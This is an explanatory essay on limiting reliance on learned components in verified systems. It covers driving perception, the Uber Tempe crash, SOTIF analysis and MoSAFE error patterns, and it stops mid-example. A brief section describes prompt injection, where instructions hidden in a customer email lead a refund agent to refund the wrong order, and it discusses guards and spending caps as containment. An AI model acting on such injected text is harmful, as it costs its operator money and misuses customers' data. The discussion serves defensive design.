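# Bounding the trust placed in learned components inside verified systems, from driving perception to language model agents

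## What it means to bound trust in a learned component

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from a written design. A neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images is one, and so is a language model that answers customers' emails. Such components now work inside systems whose other parts engineers can specify, inspect and sometimes prove correct. Bounding trust in a learned component means stating how far the safety of the whole system may depend on that component behaving well, then designing the system, or gathering evidence, so that the dependence stays within that limit.

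### A proof and its inputs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or a rule meets its specification in every situation that a model of the world allows. A well-studied case from driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, wrote the rules for motion along a lane as a mathematical model. With a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, they showed that cars obeying those rules do not collide. For one car following another, the rule sets a minimum gap:

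gap = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here v₁ is the follower's speed and v₂ the leader's, ρ is the follower's reaction time, a is its greatest acceleration, b is the braking it can be relied on to apply, and B is the leader's hardest possible braking. The first three terms give the distance the follower covers if it accelerates at a for the whole reaction time and then brakes at b. The last term subtracts the leader's shortest stopping distance. If the sum is negative, the gap is zero. A follower closer than this gap must brake at b or harder.

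The proof assumes that the positions and speeds are correct. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second and with a, b and B at 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rule requires a gap of 56.5 metres. If the leader is really travelling at 10 metres per second but the perception system reports 20, the follower applies the rule correctly and keeps 56.5 metres when it needs about 75. If the network misses the leader altogether, the follower doesn't apply the rule at all. The formula has no margin for such errors, because Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the gap is the smallest safe one, so with any shorter gap some permitted behaviour ends in a collision. Engineers who want a margin for perception error have to add it themselves, and to do that they need to know how large the errors get.

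Strauss and Mitsch claim only that their proof establishes correctness "in a model of physics", and they derive from it a runtime monitor that raises an alarm when the observed motion departs from the model. But the monitor also relies on measured values, so a wrong but physically consistent picture of the road will not raise an alarm.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, explain that if a model has a proved property, and the assumptions that tie the model to the real system hold, then the real system has the property too. Without those assumptions, the proof covers only the model. They extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers, published from 2014 to 2024, on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. Sensing and perception accounted for only 8.5% of the labels they gave these assumptions, against 53.8% for modelling.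 Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare, even though networks are common in the systems that such guarantees cover. Much of this literature therefore leaves unstated the assumptions that a learned component is most likely to violate.

Verifying the network as well can close the gap for small networks, but *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) notes that the techniques scale only to networks of modest size and that realistic sensors are hard to model. Verification also requires a formal specification of what to prove, and nobody has one for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels.

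### From perception to action

Dividing the system into parts helps show where the false input enters. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates perception, a local model, decision and action. Perception turns raw sensor data into objects with positions and speeds. The local model is the system's current picture of its surroundings, which for a car means the road layout and the other people and vehicles on the road. The decision part uses that picture to choose what to do next, and the action part carries out the choice through the steering, engine and brakes.

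A conventional controller, such as a thermostat, also has a local model, but it fills in the values by reading its sensors directly. A self-driving car needs learned components to construct its model from camera and lidar data. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that this dependence on learned perception affects safety checks. Even if the decision part is learned too, engineers can place a guard after it that checks each proposed action and can block or replace it. They can build this guard to a very high standard with conventional methods. But the guard checks an action by simulating it against the local model, so if that model comes from learned perception, the guard inherits perception's mistakes.

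In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the local model held no usable prediction that she would cross the car's path. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the case as a failure of perception and of the model built on it. Even a perfect braking rule that relied on that model would have had no reason to brake until very late. Nothing had broken down, and hazards that arise without a fault are the subject of ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard known as SOTIF.

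### Assurance and risk

Assurance, in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense, is a justified claim that failures of a given kind stay below some rate. It requires both a specific rate and evidence that supports it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, defines assurance more loosely, as grounds for "sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk while it operates within its defined scope. Any such claim should state its scope, since a failure rate measured on dry motorways in daylight is weak evidence of the rate on city streets in snow.

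The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does. Risk is severity multiplied by frequency, so a fault that costs €2,000 and occurs once in 10,000 hours of operation carries the same risk, 20 cents an hour, as one that costs €2 million and occurs once in 10 million hours. A designer can reduce risk by making failures rarer or less harmful, and for a learned component these two approaches require quite different evidence.

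### How much credit to give the learned part

When the argument for a system's safety relies on a component working, engineers say they take credit for it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of positions on how much credit a learned component should get. At one end, which they call the dependability perspective, it gets none. The safety argument treats the component as a black box that may output anything, and all the protection comes from elsewhere. At the other end, the trustworthiness perspective, the component's reliability is a premise of the argument, and engineers support that premise with evidence about how they trained, tested and restricted the component.

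The case for giving a learned component no credit starts from the traditional way of justifying critical systems, which requires the people who build and evaluate a system to understand almost completely how it works, how it can fail and what controls its hazards. Training a large network does not provide that understanding, because the weights are opaque to analysis and tests cover only a small fraction of the situations the component will meet. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) likewise start from the premise that learned components inevitably have long-tail faults, which are individually rare but together too numerous to find and remove, and that safety-critical functions therefore need verifiable monitors beside them.

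However, a guard often needs information that only learned perception can provide. An emergency brake with a plain radar can stop a car for an obstacle ahead without any neural network. But it can also brake unnecessarily, or so hard that it causes the car behind to crash into the one braking, and it does nothing about hazards outside its narrow task. Bansal and colleagues call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. They let the monitor use the learned component's outputs, which designs of this type usually prohibit, under formally derived conditions that preserve the safety guarantee.

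Regulators also have a safety reason to consider giving credit to learned components, because some AI applications, as EASA (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, observes, reduce existing risks or allow safety improvements that conventional methods could not deliver. Refusing to rely on them at all would forgo those benefits. EASA instead asks for evidence in proportion to the risk and the degree of reliance: representative data, robustness tests, a declared operational domain and monitoring after deployment. For AI-based tools that aviation organisations use, it proposes that qualification, the formal approval of a tool for its use, should match the risk when people rely on the outputs without full, independent verification. If someone does verify the outputs this way, the tool may not need qualification.

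The evidence favours the sceptics wherever an independent check is possible, because a check that works from trustworthy inputs is easier to justify than a claim about millions of trained weights. Where the check itself needs perception, some credit has to be given to a learned component, and the practical question is how small the claim can be. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a second learned system, built differently from the first, that steps in before a conventional emergency brake has to. The safety argument then only has to show that this system makes emergencies less frequent, which takes much weaker evidence than showing that it prevents crashes.

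Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, observe that as learned parts make up more of a system, developers tend to move from "safe use of AI", which means containing the component, towards "safe AI", which means trying to make the component itself trustworthy. They think this is the wrong direction and argue for external checks, partitioning and several layers of defence. They also expected less near-term progress in AI than has since occurred, but their architectural argument does not depend on that forecast. It rests on the opacity of trained networks, and greater capability does not make a network easier to inspect.

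### Language model agents

A language model is a neural network that is trained on text and responds to text with text. A language model agent is a program in which such a model chooses actions and carries them out through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a particular function. For example, an agent that handles refunds for a shop receives a customer's email, looks up the order, and issues a tool call that names the refund function, the order number and an amount. Ordinary software then moves the money. The four parts of the self-driving car are recognisable here, but one learned component does the work of several. The language model both interprets the email and decides what to do, and its working text serves as the local model. An outsider can exploit this arrangement through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent will read so that the agent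 follows them. A line in the email might tell it to refund a different order, for instance. The language model receives its operator's instructions and the customer's words as the same kind of text, and it may act on either.

### Probabilistic and worst-case bounds

Two kinds of bound can limit how much a system's safety depends on a component like this. Under a probabilistic bound, the chance of a bad output is at most ε on an occasion drawn at random from a stated range of conditions. Under a worst-case bound, the harm that follows from any possible output, however unlikely, is at most H. Li and colleagues found that papers on cyber-physical systems often blur the two by writing uncertainty as a fixed range, so a reader cannot tell whether a collision is supposed to be improbable or impossible.

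Most available bounds on driving perception are probabilistic. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification* starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a network mistakes each class for each other class, measured on a representative dataset. It uses the table to derive the probability of each perception output in each system state, then includes these probabilities in a verified model of the whole system. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) also combines statistical bounds with symbolic proof, and it lets the bounds vary with the system's state because perception errors do. Worst-case bounds exist for cars too, but they are crude. A governor that halves a shuttle's top speed cuts its maximum kinetic energy in a crash by three quarters, whatever the perception system reports, but it also makes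 every journey slower.

The refund agent can have both. Say it handles 200 requests a day, and tests support the claim that at most one request in 10,000 leads to a wrong refund. Conventional code that the model cannot alter caps each refund at $100 and each day's total at $5,000. While the tested rate holds, the expected loss is at most $2 a day. If the model goes wrong on every request, the loss is at most $5,000 a day. The first figure depends on future requests resembling the tested ones, and an attacker can break that assumption overnight by writing emails designed to cause wrong refunds. The second depends on the code that enforces the caps and on the payment records that code uses. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, produces bounds of this second kind. It is the first principle in the report on agents that accompanies the Singapore AI Safety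 Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). But a worst-case bound covers only the harm it was designed to limit, so the refund caps don't stop the same agent from sending one customer's home address to another.

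## How SOTIF analyses the conditions that make perception fail

ISO 26262, a safety standard for car electronics, covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. It assumes that the car would be safe if every part worked as specified. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published a second standard, ISO 21448, for cases where that assumption is false. In these cases, a system is dangerous even though nothing has broken, because the specification has a gap or the technology isn't good enough for the situation. The absence of unreasonable risk from such weaknesses is called the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. ISO 21448 specifically includes functions that use machine learning.

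The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A second camera running the same neural network protects a car if the first camera fails, but it doesn't help the car detect a pedestrian the network can't recognise, because both copies will miss her. ISO acknowledges that one could call such a weakness a systematic fault, but treats it separately because it needs its own measures.

### From triggering condition to harm

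SOTIF analysis starts with a functional insufficiency, a gap in a system's specification or performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour. The insufficiency can have no effect for a long time, until a triggering condition, a specific condition of the driving scenario, activates it. The affected element then produces a wrong output which, alone or combined with wrong outputs from other elements, makes the vehicle behave hazardously. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, and the hazardous behaviour is the braking.

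Hazardous behaviour causes harm only if someone is in a position to get hurt, such as a driver following closely behind, and the people involved fail to bring the situation under control. Because of this second requirement, the analysis includes human behaviour. A driver who switches on a highway function in a city may trigger hazardous behaviour directly, which ISO calls direct misuse. A driver who falls asleep while supervising the car doesn't trigger hazardous behaviour but can't correct the car's mistakes, which is indirect misuse. A camera that monitors the driver for sleepiness can have its own insufficiency and its own triggering condition, so an accident may require two triggering conditions to coincide.

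### The Tempe collision in these terms

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the 2018 Uber collision from the car's records. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, except for the last row, which draws on the NTSB's final report and *Blind Spot*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second.

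| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
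| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | On a collision course |

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so an analysis limited to faults would have found nothing. The crash closely fits SOTIF's causal chain, although the investigators did not use SOTIF's vocabulary and ISO's first text on the subject appeared ten months after the crash. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. This activated a performance insufficiency in the classifier, which could not identify her consistently.

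It also activated several insufficiencies of specification. According to the NTSB, the software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history each time it reclassified her, treated unknown objects as stationary, and assigned no expected destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The resulting output was wrong because, until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted a path for her that did not cross the car's lane. The hazardous behaviour was that the car did not brake for her.

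The false predictions used up the time the car needed to stop. Its braking was limited to 7 metres per second squared and could build up at no more than 5 metres per second cubed, so it needed about 42 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. It was roughly 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction even then would have left room to stop. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was only about 22 metres away. Uber had also specified a one-second pause before emergency braking, to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, and had ruled out hard braking that would only make a collision less severe.

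The remaining protection was the human operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. The operator looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the car struck the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. This was foreseeable indirect misuse. The NTSB found that Uber could review recordings of its operators but rarely did, and that it had removed the second operator from its test cars.

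Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified her correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). One revision made the software use tracking history when predicting paths. This change to the conventional software around the classifier makes an unstable classification much less dangerous without improving the classifier itself.

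### The process from specification to monitoring

SOTIF sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the four areas that result:

- Area 1: known and not hazardous
- Area 2: known and hazardous
- Area 3: unknown and hazardous
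- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous

Exploration moves scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2, and redesign moves them from Area 2 to Area 1. The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3 until the residual risk (the risk that remains after all protective measures) is acceptable.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, summarise the steps in the current edition of the SOTIF standard. The provisional edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), illustrates most of these steps with an emergency brake that uses radar to detect obstacles ahead.

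The analysis starts with a specification of the function, its known limits and its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. Engineers then identify hazardous behaviours without yet asking what causes them. For example, the emergency brake could brake hard for no reason, which can lead to a rear-end collision. They rate how severe the harm could be and how hard it would be for people to control the situation. If either rating is at its lowest level, the risk is acceptable and analysis of that hazard can stop.

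Otherwise they need an acceptance criterion, a statement of how much risk is tolerable. ISO's 2019 edition derives one from traffic statistics, on the principle that the brake must not expose people to more rear-end collisions than they already accept. For roads with a given speed limit, the tolerable rate is one unneeded activation in D kilometres, where

D = C × P × N × K / A

N is the number of cars in the country, K is the distance each travels in a year, and A is the number of rear-end collisions there each year. P is the share of unneeded brake activations that end in a collision, which engineers estimate by simulating many pairs of cars with varying gaps and reaction times. C is a safety margin. Suppose 30 million cars each travel 12,000 kilometres a year and have 60,000 rear-end collisions in total, or one every 6 million kilometres. If one unneeded activation in ten causes a collision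 and C is 2, the brake may activate unnecessarily at most once every 1.2 million kilometres.

Engineers next look for the causes of the hazardous behaviour, meaning the insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. For example, radar echoes from manhole covers, tunnels and drink cans can look like obstacles. If the risk from these triggers is too high, engineers modify the system by improving the sensors or algorithms, restricting the function, handing control to the driver, or making misuse less likely. In ISO's example, they limit how hard and how long the system can brake, which makes a false alarm less harmful whatever its cause.

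Engineers then test known scenarios, checking the listed triggers on a track, in simulation or on the road. In the example, they eliminate every known trigger except a moving drink can, which they accept because they assume it will rarely appear in front of a car. To find triggers nobody has listed, they explore unknown scenarios through simulation, randomised inputs and long drives that represent the target market.

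The decision to release the system depends on the residual risk from both groups. Under the 2019 criteria, a system that showed no potentially hazardous behaviour in sufficient testing can be accepted. One that did show such behaviour can be conditionally accepted if its makers provide evidence that the risk is still reasonable. The 2022 edition adds a stage after release, in which manufacturers watch for new problems in use and feed them back into the process.

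SOTIF's steps do not prescribe a particular method or failure rate. In the 2019 edition, only the objectives of each step were binding, and a manufacturer could claim compliance by arguing that it had met them. ISO likewise describes the current standard as a general framework for argument and guidance. Two manufacturers can therefore follow it and produce evidence of very different strength.

### How engineers find triggering conditions

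Engineers can start the search from a known limit, such as a camera's poor performance when facing a low sun, and ask which situations would expose it. They can also start from the situations in the operational design domain and ask which limits each might reveal.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team searches systematically for hazardous behaviours by applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to an intended behaviour. Czarnecki and Kuwajima did this for an automated speed control that brakes for stationary vehicles and keeps a safe distance from moving ones. They found four hazardous behaviours: interrupted braking, insufficient braking, unneeded hard braking and unintended acceleration. These lead to two hazards, hitting the vehicle ahead and being hit from behind. They then injected braking interruptions into a model of the car and its surroundings to judge how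 severe the results would be, and worked backwards to hazardous error patterns, which are sequences of perception errors long or large enough to cause hazardous behaviour.

Their study also shows how to narrow the search. Only conditions that affect the system's inputs can trigger a perception failure. An obstacle's colour can trigger one in a camera system because it changes the image, even though it has no effect on the consequences of failing to brake. Road friction is not a possible trigger because it leaves the image unchanged, but engineers still need to consider it when they estimate the harm, since it affects those consequences.

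Guide words can also describe human mistakes. ISO's 2019 edition gives the example of a car that loses track of the lane boundary and warns the driver to take over. The guide word "do not understand" suggests a driver who doesn't know what the warning means, and "unable" suggests one who is asleep.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is used to find unsafe commands as well as weak components. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and draws the system as controllers, including people, that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, the team considers whether harm could follow if the controller omits it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. The team then works out how each unsafe command could come about. An STPA of the Uber test programme would include the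 operator's command to take over and the managers' supervision of operators. It would therefore cover the removal of the second operator and the rarely reviewed recordings as well as the classifier.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows that SOTIF analysis can reveal risks even when a fault-based analysis finds no reason for special measures. The paper examines a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A learned perception component decides whether the road is suitable. The paper analyses unintended activation of the feature twice, first for functional safety and then for SOTIF.

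The functional safety analysis put the hazard in the "quality management" class, which calls for no special safety measures, because the driver remains responsible for the car. The SOTIF analysis also rated severity and controllability at two on a scale from zero to three, but under SOTIF these ratings were high enough to require an assessment of the residual risk. Abbaspour and colleagues then built a cause tree, which breaks a hazard down into possible root causes, and traced the problem to a hidden flaw in what the perception component had learned. They added a requirement that the car use diverse sensing methods to confirm that it is within its permitted domain. They assumed that the residual risk was too high and did not measure it, so the study shows that the two analyses classify the hazard differently but not how often the hazard would occur.

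Experts can't analyse every combination of conditions. ISO's 2019 edition includes a table of scenario factors with 7 kinds of weather, 4 times of day, 16 road features, 6 surface conditions and 10 manoeuvres. Choosing one from each list gives 26,880 combinations, without counting other road users. Combinatorial testing reduces the number by covering only every pair or triple of values. Covering every pair takes at least 160 tests, because the two longest lists have 16 and 10 entries. Software can also use an ontology, a formal vocabulary of objects and the relations they can have, to generate scenarios and discard impossible ones, such as a pedestrian crossing inside a solid wall.

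Simulation can search the remaining space of conditions automatically. An optimiser varies quantities such as a pedestrian's speed or the angle of the sun, runs the scenario, and uses a score such as the smallest distance between car and pedestrian to choose the next values. This finds bad combinations faster than random sampling, but only among conditions the simulator reproduces. People also have to decide which quantities to vary. In a review of 51 papers on SOTIF, Patel and colleagues report that one method combining combinatorial testing with sampling still depended on expert knowledge and on how its users divided continuous quantities into steps.

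Field data can reveal conditions that nobody thought to include. ISO's 2019 edition recommends driving in varied markets and weather, and seeking out awkward cases, such as lines of trucks casting long shadows across a lane, snow thrown up by a plough, and metal bridges that interfere with radar. It suggests telling test drivers that they are checking the sound system, so that they drive normally. Field data is the best source of unforeseen conditions, but also the slowest, and it can reveal a serious trigger only after that trigger has appeared on a real road.

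### What the neural network is in this analysis

Under SOTIF, engineers catalogue the situations in which a neural network performs poorly. An entry might record that a pedestrian detector performs badly when low sun is behind the pedestrian. It doesn't have to identify the weights or internal features responsible, so engineers can use the method on networks whose internal workings nobody can explain. In the Tempe crash, for example, they can trace the causal chain without knowing why the classifier switched between a vehicle and a bicycle.

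Each entry in the catalogue supports only a limited conclusion. If a detector passes tests with the sun at 10 degrees and at 20 degrees, engineers usually infer that it works at 15, but they have no written design to derive that from. Retraining can also change the catalogue, because a new version may fix one weakness and introduce another. ISO's 2019 edition therefore calls for engineers to retest, on every release, the triggers that produced potentially hazardous behaviour, although they can reduce the scope of retesting if they justify it.

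ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from 2024, extends the analysis to how developers build an AI element. It covers the element's safety requirements, datasets, design, training, testing, and monitoring in use, as well as the argument that connects this evidence. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as a complement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, for use when a safety-critical component contains an AI model.

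The 2019 SOTIF text had only a short annex on training. It recommended checking the labels on training images and testing the network on separately collected data, in case the network had learned a coincidental correlation. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers can trace poor performance in low sun to a shortage of low-sun images in the dataset, and write a requirement to correct it. This gives them a better way to act on an entry in the catalogue, but they still need tests to show whether the correction worked.

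ISO is also revising ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. Work began on 14 October 2025, according to the project page of DIN, Germany's standards body. Serbia's standards institute lists the new version as a working draft, with a date of 3 July 2026. According to ISO's French project page, the second edition will replace the 2022 text, which remains in force for now.

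### What the standard leaves out

ISO 21448 excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers and harm that a technology causes directly, such as eye damage from a lidar beam. It also excludes airbags, stability control and other established systems that already have trusted methods. For learned components, the most important exclusions are cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers, and deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use.

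Foreseeable misuse is within SOTIF's scope, so the boundary depends partly on intention. SOTIF covers a driver who stops paying attention, but not one who attaches a false hand to the steering wheel to fool a sensor, an example from the draft of the current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021). ISO's 2019 edition discusses a painted illusion of a child running into the road, which some areas use to slow drivers down and which could cause a car to brake unnecessarily. The same picture would be a security problem if someone painted it to attack automated cars.

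The separation is practical because attacks undermine SOTIF's estimates of how often triggering conditions occur. Traffic data can support such an estimate for fog or low sun, but an attacker chooses whatever condition makes the system fail. An attacker undermines the refund agent's tested error rate in the same way.

### Whether the list can ever be complete

Critics can object that nobody can show a list of triggers to be complete, because the world always contains situations nobody has thought of. This matters in practice because many rare triggers can add up to a substantial risk. Suppose a car has 1,000 unlisted triggers and each causes hazardous behaviour once in 100 million kilometres. Together they cause it once in 100,000 kilometres. A test of a million kilometres would produce about ten hazardous events, almost all from different triggers, and removing those triggers would lower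 the total rate by only about 1%. Engineers could repeat this many times and keep finding new triggers at nearly the same rate.

In the 2019 edition of its text, ISO asks engineers to shrink Area 3 as far as they can with an acceptable level of effort and to argue that it is "sufficiently small", so safety doesn't depend on a complete list of triggers. Representative driving can support that argument because it measures the combined rate of all triggers, listed or not. In the example above, ten events in a million kilometres would put the rate at about one in 100,000 kilometres, even though 990 triggers remain unknown. That would be enough to show that the system fails an acceptance criterion of one event in 1.2 million kilometres.

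This answers the logical objection well, but the argument then depends on the quality of the test. The driving has to resemble future use, and a change to the software or the area of operation weakens the evidence. ISO acknowledges that the distances can also become impractical, and it allows simulation and experience with similar systems to replace some of the driving, but each substitute relies on its own assumptions about what might go wrong. A low average failure rate can also hide a failure that is certain to occur in one place, so the 2019 edition separately rejects cases such as a particular structure that always makes a car brake excessively.

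Because of this objection, engineers cannot claim that a SOTIF analysis has found every dangerous situation, but they can still argue that the remaining risk is low. That argument is strongest when the design also includes a worst-case limit, such as the cap on the emergency brake's force and duration.

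## From a network's errors to the risk of the whole system

A SOTIF analysis gives engineers a list of conditions in which a network performs badly. To decide whether the system is safe enough to release, they also need to know how much those errors add to its crash rate. Developers usually report a perception network's performance as a percentage of single images, while acceptance criteria limit crashes per kilometre or per hour. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, observe that safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, tend not to connect the two measures. They cite a template with sample claims that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the detector's errors affect the crash rate.

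Engineers can relate a network's errors to the risk of the whole system by working backwards from a crash. They find the sequences of errors that could cause it, then derive a limit on how often the network may produce them. They can also work forwards from the network's measured errors to compute how likely the whole system is to reach a dangerous state.

### Errors as sequences

A detector processes many images, or frames, every second. If it misses a stopped car in one frame and finds it in the next, the vehicle can brake slightly harder and still stop in time, but if it misses the car for two seconds, the vehicle may no longer be able to stop. In the car-following simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the frequency of detection prevented more collisions up to about 75%, after which the success rate levelled off.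 The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

For this reason, Czarnecki and Kuwajima extend SOTIF's causal chain with a model of errors over time, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM). In STEAM, a hazardous behaviour pattern specifies how far and for how long a vehicle must depart from its intended behaviour to become dangerous. A hazardous error pattern is the counterpart for one component, and can be as simple as "at least 19 missed frames out of 150". That pattern covers a huge number of sequences, from 19 misses in one block to 19 scattered over the whole approach.

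### Working backwards from a crash

Their companion method, Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE), derives these patterns from a model of the vehicle and its software. In the main case study, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches a stationary vehicle. It should brake gently, at 1 metre per second squared, and stop 5 metres short. The driving policy keeps recalculating the braking it needs:

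required braking = v² / 2(d − 5)

Here v is the car's speed and d is its distance from the vehicle ahead, in metres. If something interrupts the braking, d shrinks faster than planned and the formula then gives a higher braking rate, up to the car's limit of 8 metres per second squared. Braking harder can make up for a short interruption, but not for a long one.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima injected interruptions into the model and pessimistically assumed that the car speeds up during each one unless it is already at its top speed. Two interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds led to a collision at 6 metres per second. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds, placed at the worst moment, led to the same impact speed. They only have to consider the total length of the interruptions because they rely on a theorem that one interruption can always do more harm than several with the same total. The severity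 classes below run from S0, the least serious, to S3, and come from injury statistics.

| Total interruption | Highest possible impact speed | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

The model's equations also give the worst moment for an interruption. The shortest interruption that can cause contact comes late in the approach, when the car has slowed to about 2.5 metres per second and is about 8 metres from the stationary vehicle.

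The next step uses weakest preconditions, an idea from program verification. The weakest precondition of a result is the broadest condition on a program's input that guarantees the result. Programmers normally apply the idea to results they want, but MoSAFE applies it to a failure, so the precondition is the set of all input errors that would cause that failure. Engineers start at the brakes and work back through the software, one component at a time.

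In this case, two conventional components, a tracker and a driving policy, connect the detector to the brakes. The driving policy brakes only for vehicles that the tracker reports, so the car does not brake in any time step when the tracker reports nothing. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and 19 or more steps without braking out of 150 may cause a collision. The tracker combines recent detections and keeps reporting a vehicle until the detector has missed it for a set number of consecutive frames. It can therefore make up for some of the detector's misses, and in the model it never adds any.

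The exact set of detector errors that would make the tracker fail is awkward to write down. Czarnecki and Kuwajima replace it with a larger, simpler set that contains every sequence with at least 19 misses in 150 frames. This set includes all the dangerous sequences and many harmless ones, so any upper limit on its probability also limits the probability of the dangerous ones.

The derivation stops at the detector, because nobody can describe which images will make a deep network miss a car. Engineers have to test how often the network produces the pattern, but they now know what to count and how low the rate must be. Suppose the acceptance criterion allows one collision of this kind in 10 million kilometres, and the car approaches a stationary vehicle once every 10 kilometres. If every occurrence of the pattern might end in a collision, the detector may produce it in at most one in a million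 approaches.

### Testing the derived limit

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method against a complete self-driving software stack in a detailed simulator. After they fitted the model's parameters to that car and added its reaction delays, the model predicted that the car could safely miss 7 frames, or 16 if the detector had already found the stationary vehicle, because the tracker could then cover another 9. They then removed the detector's output for 23 to 27 consecutive frames, at the worst moment according to the model, and ran each case 100 times. The car never crashed with 23 missed frames, crashed in 17% of runs with 24, and crashed in every run with 27. The model was too cautious mainly because the software accelerated the car less during the gaps than the model assumed.

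The car needed 56 frames to stop in this scenario, so the hazardous error pattern was set at 24 or more misses within 56 consecutive frames. The threshold of 24 has weaker support than the model's 16, which follows from explicit assumptions about how the car moves. It is based on 100 runs without a collision, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. A cautious engineer could keep the limit of 16 and accept a stricter requirement on the detector.

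The 500 simulation runs took only seven and a half hours on one desktop computer because the model had already identified the worst timing. Czarnecki and Kuwajima estimate that a search without the model would have needed orders of magnitude more runs, because it would have had to try many arrangements of missed frames.

A hazardous error pattern is specific to one vehicle in one scenario, so engineers can't reuse it for another design. In another stopped-car example, from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops the car after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more, for a total of 14, lead to a crash. A detector good enough for one vehicle may be inadequate for another with a different tracker or weaker brakes. If engineers retrain the detector and change nothing else, they can keep the pattern and only have to repeat the tests.

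The same analysis can show which errors matter little. If the car in the case study brakes 14% less than it should throughout the approach, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. Even at half the required braking, it overshoots by less than 2 metres, which is within the 5-metre margin. Required braking depends on the square of speed, so halving it corresponds to underestimating the car's speed by 29%. The policy corrects for such an error as the gap closes, but it cannot respond to an undetected vehicle.

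MoSAFE needs components that exchange information people can interpret, such as a list of vehicles and distances. Some newer driving systems consist mainly of neural networks that pass internal numerical representations to one another. Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge that their derivation doesn't work for these systems, because engineers can't state what a missed vehicle would look like in those numbers.

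### Ten missed frames in a row

Once engineers have identified a hazardous error pattern, they must estimate its probability, and they can easily get the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the pattern is ten consecutive missed frames, and tests show that the detector misses a stopped car in 5% of frames. If misses are independent, the chance of missing ten given frames in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

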